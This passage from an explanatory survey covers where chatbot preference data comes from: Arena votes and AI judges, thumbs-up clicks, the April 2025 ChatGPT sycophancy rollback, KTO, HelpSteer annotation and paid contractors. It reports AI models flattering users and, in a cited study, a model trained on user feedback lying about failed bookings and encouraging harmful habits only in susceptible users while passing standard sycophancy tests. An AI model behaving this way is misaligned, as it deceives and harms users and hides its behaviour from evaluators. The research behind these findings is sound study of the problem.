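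To test whether Arena's data was useful, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. On 500 difficult Arena prompts, the versions beat a model from Meta 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. Arena objected that an AI judge, not people, had decided the winners. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many places a company would gain on the leaderboard, but it is good evidence that Arena data teaches a model to answer Arena's kind of question. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The researchers took this as a sign of overfitting, although training on conversations would not be expected to add much factual knowledge.

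Recent data is especially useful because users repeat prompts. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Arena's filter for common prompts, which it strengthened three months after the paper came out, should reduce this advantage.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps its old results while the questions change, so its score may no longer be comparable with those of newer models. Since July 2025 Arena has given less weight to battles that occur often, which corrects for unequal numbers of votes but not for changes in the questions.

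Arena has accepted some of the criticism. It now keeps a public list of retired models, and since September 2025 it has marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. But it has not adopted the paper's main recommendation, to publish the scores of all privately tested versions. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions, withdraw them, and receive conversation data from the tests. An earlier version of the policy, from LMArena, limited this data to 20% of the votes, and the current one gives no limit. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the selective publication of scores, and the current rules leave that problem largely in place.

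### Replacing voters with AI judges

New models have to wait for votes, so in July 2026 Arena introduced provisional scores from a reward model trained on earlier votes. The new model answers real prompts from the site, the reward model scores its answers and another model's, and Arena converts the difference in scores into a fractional vote. This is much faster, but the provisional scores will reflect any preference for length that the reward model has learned from past voters.

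General-purpose language models can also act as judges, but their preferences don't always match people's. Arena reported in September 2026 that models choose their own answers 70% more often than humans do. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judgements of longer work. Users submitted a dataset and a question, received two complete analyses from unnamed models and chose the better one. The site collected 2,038 votes from 779 users in four months.

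The researchers then had three language models judge 500 of the same pairs. People chose the report with more figures 13.0% more often than the AI judges did on average, and the one with more pages 11.3% more often. The judges more often favoured analyses that used more software tools and produced more files, and their explanations emphasised checks, consistent numbers and statistical support. Users most often gave completeness as their reason.

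This doesn't show whether the human or AI judgements were better, because Sun and colleagues had no correct answers to compare them with. A figure can make a result much easier to understand, or make a weak analysis look thorough. A long record of tool use may reflect careful checking or wasted effort. Either way, a developer who replaces human votes with AI judgements would be training for a different kind of report.

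## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down from users: the ChatGPT update of April 2025

Unlike Arena's visitors, who come to compare models, most chatbot users want to get something done. They see one answer at a time, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath it. Their clicks cost the developer almost nothing and cover everything people use the chatbot for. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on such clicks, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

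### What a click measures

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer enough to click, but not whether a plainer or more critical answer would have been more useful.

Users also rarely rate answers. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) followed 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant for nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and the researchers think most people don't want to interrupt their work. Users of Meta's chatbot can hold a finger on an answer to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages get one. These hearts are most common in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to say goodbye.

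The share of positive clicks depends on which users click. Suppose an answer satisfies 800 of 1,000 users, and 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs-up while 3% of the others click thumbs-down. The answer gets 8 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 57%. If a compliment at the end makes satisfied users twice as likely to click, approval rises to 73%, even though the answer still satisfies only 800 users.

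### Training without pairs

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that needs only one answer and a label of good or bad. Its full name is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who studied how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. KTO uses the same log-ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probability for an answer as DPO does. Call this r. Instead of comparing the r of two answers, KTO compares the r of one answer with z, an estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference model on average. In the basic version, the loss is

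1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a good answer, and 1 − σ(β(z − r)) for a bad one,

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. With β at 0.1, r at 10 and z at 2, the loss is 0.31 if the user liked the answer and 0.69 if not. Training raises the probability of liked answers relative to the model's general drift and lowers that of disliked ones. If bad labels outnumber good ones ten to one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each good label 10 to 15 times the weight.

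The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so KTO learns little from a label that strongly contradicts the model. This limits the damage from random errors, at the risk of ignoring difficult but correct examples. It doesn't protect against flattery, because a flattering answer that the model already gives now and then starts with r close to z, where the curve is steepest and KTO learns most.

In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data. A model trained with KTO on the rest won 63% of its comparisons with reference answers, against 60% for a model trained with DPO on the full pairs, a difference within the margin of error. However, they had made the good and bad labels by splitting up existing preference pairs, so the test shows that KTO can work without pairs, but not that it can work with clicks from a small, self-selected group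 of users.

Another approach is to train a reward model to predict the click. Han and colleagues took a million answers from Meta's chatbot and trained a model to estimate the probability that each would receive a heart. They raised the share of answers with hearts in the training data from 0.1% to 10%, since otherwise the model would have seen almost no positive examples. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative example, including good answers to users who never react to anything. The model also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give them hearts.

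### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's reinforcement learning for ChatGPT uses several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. They included fresher data, changes to how the model used its memory of users, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

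*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published on 29 April, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. OpenAI was in a position to know that the model was sycophantic and that its training included the new reward signal, but it was more tentative about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each of the changes in the update may have contributed. It believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. Neither post reports an experiment that removed only the reward based on users' ratings, so nobody outside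 OpenAI can tell how much of the problem it caused.

It is also unclear how new the practice was. The April post describes learning from thumbs as a normal part of training, while the May post calls the reward signal "additional". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood this to be the first time OpenAI had added such a reward, and he thought including thumbs-up data at all was "risky".

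OpenAI's automated tests before the launch had generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users had also tried the model and seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the trial probably shared the bias of the new reward signal. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had reacted well, and later called this the wrong decision.

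By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, to let problems with behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and to take its testers' impressions more seriously. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight when it used feedback, but it did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

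### How much people reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already found a preference for answers that agree with the user in human comparisons, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, using GPT-4 to record how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a model like Bradley-Terry, in which the gap between two scores is a weighted sum of these differences. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in new pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

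A single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points, and agreement with the user consistently had one of the strongest effects. Truthfulness also improved an answer's chances. A six-point advantage seldom decides a comparison, but the error is systematic. HH-RLHF's annotators judged their own conversations, so the beliefs an answer agreed with were often the annotator's own.

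Sharma, Tong and colleagues also tested whether people can be persuaded to prefer a false answer. For each of 266 misconceptions, five crowdworkers chose between an answer that corrected it and a persuasive one that endorsed it. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so their mistakes came from persuasion rather than from enjoying agreement. The reward model behind Claude 2, trained partly on human comparisons, scored the false answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

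Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran an experiment closer to thumbs-up feedback, because each participant saw only one kind of answer. They had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either did or did not take their side. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that research on sycophancy neglects how people perceive the answers, but in this experiment at least, people perceived the more agreeable advice as better.

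Preference data is probably not the only source of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, while every version with further training sometimes did. That further training begins with imitating sample conversations, before any preference data is used. Sharma, Tong and colleagues also found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which then increased some forms of sycophancy.

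### What models learn from user feedback

Before the ChatGPT update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had simulated training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small Meta model with repeated rounds of KTO, using feedback from other language models that played the users. Some of these simulated users rewarded bad answers. Some wanted encouragement for a harmful habit, and others were pleased to hear that a booking had succeeded because they could not see that it had failed. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging the habits and lying about the bookings.

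The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations susceptible in this way. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could recognise the susceptible users from what they revealed about themselves, so it could please them without losing the approval of the others. This model scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

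Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding safety data, including HH-RLHF, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the model learned to talk users out of booking instead of lying to them. The researchers simulated the users and decided what those users would reward, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how common such feedback is.

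Meta has tested a milder form on users of its chatbot. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted heart reactions. Each version received at least a million user prompts.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
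| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The answers became more cheerful but did not get longer, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get a heart, and the model with the highest weight sometimes produced goodbyes in the middle of a conversation, turn after turn. Han and colleagues say that helpfulness was maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the score.

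Ratings from Claude users show a similar conflict between approval and users' interests. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a model to search over 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to hand over personal decisions to Claude. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and showed signs of regret, but most people rate an answer before they can know how it will turn out.

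Users never saw a more careful answer, so these ratings can't show that they would have liked one less. In a separate test with 360 artificial prompts, Sharma, McCain and colleagues used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best of up to 32 answers. The share of harmful answers changed little, so a reward model trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness may at least not make the problem worse.

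### The case for user feedback

Users know what they wanted from a conversation, while paid annotators follow a developer's instructions and often judge other people's conversations. User feedback also keeps up with new uses of the chatbot. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) finds that real conversations are more varied than those in HH-RLHF and in HelpSteer2, a dataset from paid annotators. A thumbs-down also helps developers find failures, since OpenAI says it usually means something went wrong.

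Clicks are also weakly related to longer-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues found that when the share of hearts a new user gave was ten percentage points higher, the odds of that user still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher. Their reward model also predicted how many hearts ten earlier models would receive, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual results. A developer could use such a reward model to spot a drop in satisfaction before a launch, without training the chatbot on its scores, but it would have given a sycophantic chatbot a good score.

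Users give feedback more often in their next messages than by clicking. Nam and colleagues found signs of approval or frustration in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as had clicks. Most were negative, probably because satisfied users have less reason to comment. The signs were labelled automatically, and the labels matched human judgement in 75% of the cases checked. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) concludes that such messages help developers understand users but are noisy as training data.

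Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts in training only for answers that already score highly on helpfulness. This should stop a chatbot from saying goodbye for no reason. It would do less to prevent flattery, because the annotators whose comparisons define helpfulness also tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

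## Trained and paid annotators: HelpSteer and the contractor workforce

Chatbot users give feedback only when they choose to, and without instructions on what makes an answer good. Developers who want more control pay trained annotators to compare answers under written instructions, usually through a company that recruits and manages them. Most of this data is secret. The main exception is HelpSteer, a series of public datasets from the chip company Nvidia.

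### How Nvidia collected HelpSteer

In the first HelpSteer dataset, from 2023, a single annotator rated each answer. For its successor, described in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia used at least three. The researchers took most of the prompts from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, and language models wrote nearly all the answers. The vendor Scale AI recruited about 1,000 annotators in the US. Nvidia didn't expect them to know programming or foreign languages, so it removed prompts that required either. If three annotators' helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points on a five-point scale, two more annotators rated the answer.

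The annotators also compared the two answers to each prompt. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published these comparisons a few months later in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The scale had six grades, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. Annotators could also reject both answers, a seventh option, and they wrote a short reason for each choice. They were instructed to prioritize how well an answer followed the prompt, then its correctness, formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter answer if everything else was equal. "Slightly better" was for small differences or matters of taste, and "much better" was for larger ones, such as when one answer was correct and the other wrong.

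To turn these judgements into one label, Nvidia averaged the three most similar judgements of each pair and rounded the result. It dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. For example, a pair scored −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped because the closest three scores (−1, 2 and 3) span four points. This rule removed about 10% of the pairs. Another 22% averaged to zero, and Nvidia left them out of training. The final dataset has 7,118 pairs. Researchers have since used HelpSteer2 to test cleaning methods.

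Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, extended the method to 40,476 comparisons, with over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Three of the four parts required specialists:

| Part | Comparisons | Special requirement | Vendor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 18,638 | None | Scale AI |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | A relevant degree | Scale AI |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | Scale AI |
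| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | Translated |

The multilingual part covers 13 languages, with Chinese making up 30%, and the code part covers 14 programming languages. No part combines the two, so the dataset has no programming questions in Chinese. The specialist requirements changed where annotators came from. People in the US made up 57% of annotators for the general part but only 25% for code, where 20% were from India and 15% from Egypt. Annotators could search the web to check facts, but Nvidia prohibited them from using language models.

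### What the agreement figures show

Nvidia measured agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones and ranges from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. For HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa was 0.489 on the raw judgements. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers removed outliers and disputed pairs, and to 0.878 after they also removed pairs whose judgements averaged to zero. HelpSteer3-Preference reached 0.890 after similar filtering. In both papers, Nvidia treats the higher figures as a sign of reliable data.

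But this filter would produce a high kappa even if the annotators had clicked at random. If three people choose at random among the six grades, their judgements will fall within two points of each other on 28% of the pairs, and kappa on those pairs will be about 0.8. The raw figure of 0.489 is better evidence that Nvidia's annotators were paying attention. So is the fact that the filter removed only about 10% of the pairs, since it would have removed 72% if they had clicked at random.

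The filter also cannot remove a pair with five valid judgements, because at least three of the five will favour the same answer, and three judgements on the same side are never more than two points apart. If five annotators give −3, −3, 2, 2 and 3, the closest three are 2, 2 and 3, and the label becomes 2. The dataset then records a clear win for the second answer, although two of the five annotators thought it much worse. Nvidia added annotators to disputed pairs, which made this filter less likely to exclude those pairs.

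### Reward models trained on HelpSteer

Wang, Dong and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on several datasets and tested each version on RewardBench. The version trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%. Training on HH-RLHF, a dataset about 15 times larger, gave 73.9%, and training on the first HelpSteer gave 66.1%. Careful annotation probably explains part of the difference, but HelpSteer2 also had answers from newer models.

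For HelpSteer3-Preference, Nvidia used two harder tests. RM-Bench contains wrong answers that may differ from the right one by a single word, and JudgeBench tests whether a model can recognise correct answers to difficult questions. The reward models in the table all started from the same Llama model.

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 68.6% |
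| HelpSteer3-Preference, three English parts | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, all parts | 78.5% | 68.9% |

Wang, Zeng and colleagues report an improvement of about ten points over earlier reward models. They compare the best result on each test, taken from two different models, with the results of older reward models that had different starting points. With the same starting point, the best results are about five points above those of HelpSteer2-Preference. Training on all four parts together gained only 1.2 points on RM-Bench and 0.3 points on JudgeBench, despite using more than four times as much data.

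The parts may have worked badly together because their annotators had different labelling habits. In the three parts that Scale AI managed, most labels were close to 2 or −2, while in Translated's part they clustered around zero. The researchers suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers closer in quality.

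The reward models also differed in how much they favoured length. When the right and wrong answers were both short, the English and multilingual models each picked the right one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was longer, the multilingual model's accuracy fell to 78% and the English model's to 60%. Nvidia's guidelines penalise unnecessary length, but a reward model can still learn to favour length if the better answers in its training pairs are usually longer, even when every label is correct.

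The English model was nevertheless more useful for RLHF. It raised a Llama model's score on Arena Hard, where an AI judge compares answers to difficult prompts, from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual model raised it to only 69.8. The judge may favour longer answers, so these scores aren't enough to tell which reward model was better.

The annotators' instructions also affect what a reward model learns. Nvidia told the code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their judgements scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, where only correctness counts and guessing would give 50%.

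The written reasons were less useful for training. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a model to write out a reason before naming the better answer, and it scored 88.1% on RewardBench. A version that only named the better answer scored 90.0%. The training set had under 7,000 examples, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from more or better-structured reasons. People can also still use the written reasons to check an annotator's work.

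### How preference strength enters the loss

Ordinary Bradley-Terry training treats "slightly better" and "much better" as the same win. There are two simple ways to include preference strength, m, which is 1, 2 or 3 in HelpSteer2-Preference. The margin method, which Meta used for Llama 2, subtracts m from the gap between the two scores. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues instead proposed multiplying the whole loss by m:

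margin loss = −ln σ(gap − m), weighted loss = −m × ln σ(gap),

where σ is the same curve as before. For the earlier example, in which the chosen answer's score is 0.8 higher, the losses are:

| Preference strength | Ordinary loss | Margin loss | Weighted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, slightly better | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| 2, better | 0.37 | 1.46 | 0.74 |
| 3, much better | 0.37 | 2.31 | 1.11 |

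The margin method pushes the gap well above m, so it assumes that one grade on the annotators' scale corresponds to one unit of score. The weighted method doesn't assume this, and has the same effect as including a pair two or three times in the dataset.

Weighting can change which answer wins. Suppose 60% of annotators think answer A is slightly better and 40% think B is much better. Unweighted training on their separate judgements would rank A first. With weights of 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better", A's supporters count for 0.6 and B's for 1.2, so B gets two thirds of the total. This partly answers Whitfill and Slocum's objection that Bradley-Terry ignores how much a difference matters. But weighting also gives an annotator who always clicks "much better" three times the influence of a cautious one, and it would give Scale AI's parts of HelpSteer3-Preference more influence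 per pair than Translated's.

On RewardBench, the ordinary and margin methods both scored 91.5%, and the weighted method scored 92.7%. Chance may explain part of this small gain. With DPO, the same three methods scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, with a margin of error of about three points.

Nvidia could also compare ratings with choices, because the same annotators had produced both. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%, about the same as the weighted method. Training that model further on the weighted choices raised its score to 93.7%. The choices probably added information because annotators often preferred one of two equally rated answers. Among pairs with the same helpfulness rating, 45.5% had a winner after averaging.

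### Do strong judgements predict better?

Training on preference strength makes sense only if strong judgements are more informative than weak ones. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3-Preference in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. They hid one annotator's judgement at a time and used the others to predict which answer that annotator had chosen, keeping only cases where the others agreed on a winner. The hidden annotator agreed with the others only slightly more often when their preference was strong, 100% of the time when its average strength was 2.5 or more and 96.35% when it was 1.5 or less.

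However, Nvidia's filter guarantees the 100%. If two annotators gave 2 and 3, a third who preferred the other answer would have given −1 or lower, at least four points from the 3, so the three judgements could not appear together in the released data. A dissenting third judgement can remain in the data only if the other two annotators both chose "slightly better". The test therefore can't show how well strong judgements predict other people's choices. Measuring that would require Nvidia's unfiltered judgements. Khorasani and colleagues do warn that their result does not imply universal agreement.

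Developers can also infer preference strength from other information. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts a group of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and applies the Plackett-Luce model to this order. Where the model would normally use an answer's score, the method uses the gap between the two answers' scores in each comparison. It adds an artificial item with a score of zero at the bottom of the order, so that the chosen answer in every comparison should score higher than the rejected one. Because the method uses only the order, it doesn't need to assume that "much better" is three times as strong as "slightly better". It can also sort each annotator's comparisons separately, so differences in how people use the scale don't distort the result.

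They tested three signs of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset with four judgements per pair from 227 crowdworkers. Using agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, by 3.0 points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. Using the strength that annotators stated added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response time did poorly, perhaps because annotators also had to explain their choices, so the time they spent writing hid how quickly they had decided.

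MultiPref recorded only two levels of stated strength, so a finer scale might do better. HelpSteer's labels also combine stated strength with agreement, because Nvidia averages three judgements. Two votes for "much better" (3) and one for "slightly better" (1) average to 2.33, which rounds to 2, even though two of the three annotators chose 3.

### Buying preference data

Most developers don't publish this kind of data, so little is known publicly about how they obtain it. Lambert describes the process from the buyer's side. A developer first has to find a vendor, and new customers may struggle because vendors favour customers with large budgets or well-known names. The developer and vendor then agree on detailed instructions covering priorities and unusual cases. Annotators for mathematics and programming are in such demand that buyers have to book them weeks ahead.

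A typical contract runs for about six weeks, with a new batch of data every week. The developer uses the first batches to find misunderstandings and clarify the instructions, and discards more of this early data than of the later data. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. Lambert says that a small contract costs about $500,000 and that some vendors delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

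The timing is difficult because developers want on-policy data. They have to train on each batch quickly enough for the next one to contain answers from the improved model. If their training system isn't ready, the annotators keep comparing answers from a model that the developers may already plan to replace. Developers can't always postpone the work, because vendors schedule annotators well in advance. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that no final model used.

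Quality control adds to the cost. Nvidia and Scale AI discarded about half of the annotations they collected for HelpSteer2, which roughly doubled the cost of each one they kept.

Contracts often prohibit the buyer from publishing the data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model's human preference data was fully public along with the methods used to collect it. He names the HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent releases of human preferences. Many smaller teams avoid the expense of human data by using judgements from AI models or existing reward models.

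### OpenAI's contractors

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of contractors who review real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. The article, published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, is based on leaked documents. The contractors read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several answers. Under their instructions, answers should be helpful, accurate, and written in a clear and natural style. Part of their work is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic.

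A contractor judging someone else's conversation has less reason to reward flattery than the person being flattered. Lambert also asks whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the answers. But a contractor can misunderstand what the user wanted. Writing a summary first lets a reviewer see such a misunderstanding. Similarly, OpenAI's earlier annotators wrote down what a summary meant to them before reading the original post.

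The contractors sometimes also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. OpenAI removes usernames and uses a model to delete personal information from the conversations, but acknowledges that some remains.

In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reports that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. One said this happened "all the time". Another admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects", and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse and immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

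Other contractors check the work for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, certain punctuation habits and suspiciously fast completion. Under their instructions, they must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and they may not use AI detection tools, because these are unreliable. They may not use AI themselves, even to correct grammar or translate. They also may not tell contractors why they suspect them, since that would make AI use easier to hide. A wrongly suspected contractor therefore can't respond to the specific reasons for the suspicion. The reporting doesn't establish how common AI use is or how often reviewers accuse someone wrongly.

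Contractors who copy a model's choices add the model's biases to data that the developer believes came from people. If several contractors copy the same model, their shared errors also raise the agreement rate. A contractor who only asks a model to polish a written explanation may still have made an honest choice.

Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating answers too. That is probably right for one person in a large workforce. If saboteurs make 2% of all judgements and always pick the worse answer, a true preference of 90% appears in the data as about 88%. One person can do more damage in a smaller team. About 20 people produced 80% of Anthropic's early data, so each of them contributed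 about 4% on average.

### What checks on annotators can catch

Vendors can show annotators the same comparison twice, include test comparisons with an obvious answer, or have a second person review the work. How well these checks should work depends on what the annotator is doing wrong:

| Problem | Repeated comparisons | Attention tests | Second reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random clicking | Usually catch it | Usually catch it | Often catches it |
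| Deliberately picking the worse answer | Miss it if the person is consistent | Catch it unless the person recognises the tests | Often catches it |
| Copying an AI's choice | Usually miss it | Usually miss it | May notice AI-written reasons |
| Preferring long or confident answers | Miss it | Miss it unless the tests target it | Misses it if the reviewer shares the preference |

Someone who clicks at random will contradict themselves on about half of the repeated comparisons. If a careful annotator does so on 10%, 20 repetitions will produce about two contradictions from the careful annotator and ten from the random clicker. Attention tests are even better at catching people who always click at random, who have about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten in a row. But someone who clicks at random only a fifth of the time has about a 35% chance of passing all ten. Like the off-topic answers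 in RSI Arena, attention tests are also of little use for judging how someone handles difficult comparisons.

Second reviewers are the most useful check on difficult work because they can look up facts and read the annotator's reasons. In HelpSteer2, at least two people reviewed every annotation, and agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 during the project. It's unclear how much the reviews contributed to this rise, because Nvidia also clarified its instructions, kept only the three most similar ratings and removed annotators who often disagreed with others.

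Removing annotators who disagree with the others can exclude people with unusual tastes, as Cai and Li's filter could, and people who notice an error that everyone else missed. If two of three annotators copy their choices from the same model, the third will look unreliable.

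## Annotators who disagree: PRISM and Community Alignment

Nvidia removed annotators who often disagreed with the others. PRISM and Community Alignment instead recruited people who were likely to disagree, asked for their personal opinions and recorded who gave each one. A developer can use such data to check whether a model still reflects a minority's preferences after training.

### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. The British and American samples roughly matched the census in age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, the researchers recruited country by country so that no region would dominate.

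Each participant first completed a survey about their background and values, then held about six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about a subject that divides people in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers per turn. Participants received no guidelines on what makes an answer good. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers.

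In the survey, participants agreed that accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, rating their importance between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided on whether a model should fit their values, which received an average importance rating of 54.

The models' rankings varied with the participants and the subject. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. Zephyr-7B did well on controversial subjects but not in unrestricted conversations, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of these shifts may be chance, because rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot. Participants wrote their own prompts, so different groups were partly judging answers to different questions. However, people still differed when they had asked the same thing, such as whether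 God exists.

In the US sample, even the most popular model won only 45% of the time when it was among the four on screen. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model will satisfy everyone. They may be right, but the 45% is weak evidence. Even someone with stable tastes would switch between models, because no one model gives the best answer to every prompt.

A model that suits people better on average can also leave a minority worse off. When 100 randomly chosen white Americans picked the model for everyone, their choice tended to suit the population as a whole better than the choice of 100 representative Americans, but it suited non-white participants less.

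### Community Alignment

PRISM's participants could only choose between the answers they were given. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that such answers are usually too alike to reveal what divides people. Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, and all four answers are secular. People who would prefer an answer that draws on their faith and people who would prefer a secular one both have to choose on other grounds, such as tone, so the data won't show that their preferences differ.

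The researchers, most of them at Meta, first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked one of four answers to each. One was an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama 3.3, and the researchers had chosen the other three to express different values. They focused on two scales that political scientists derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression.

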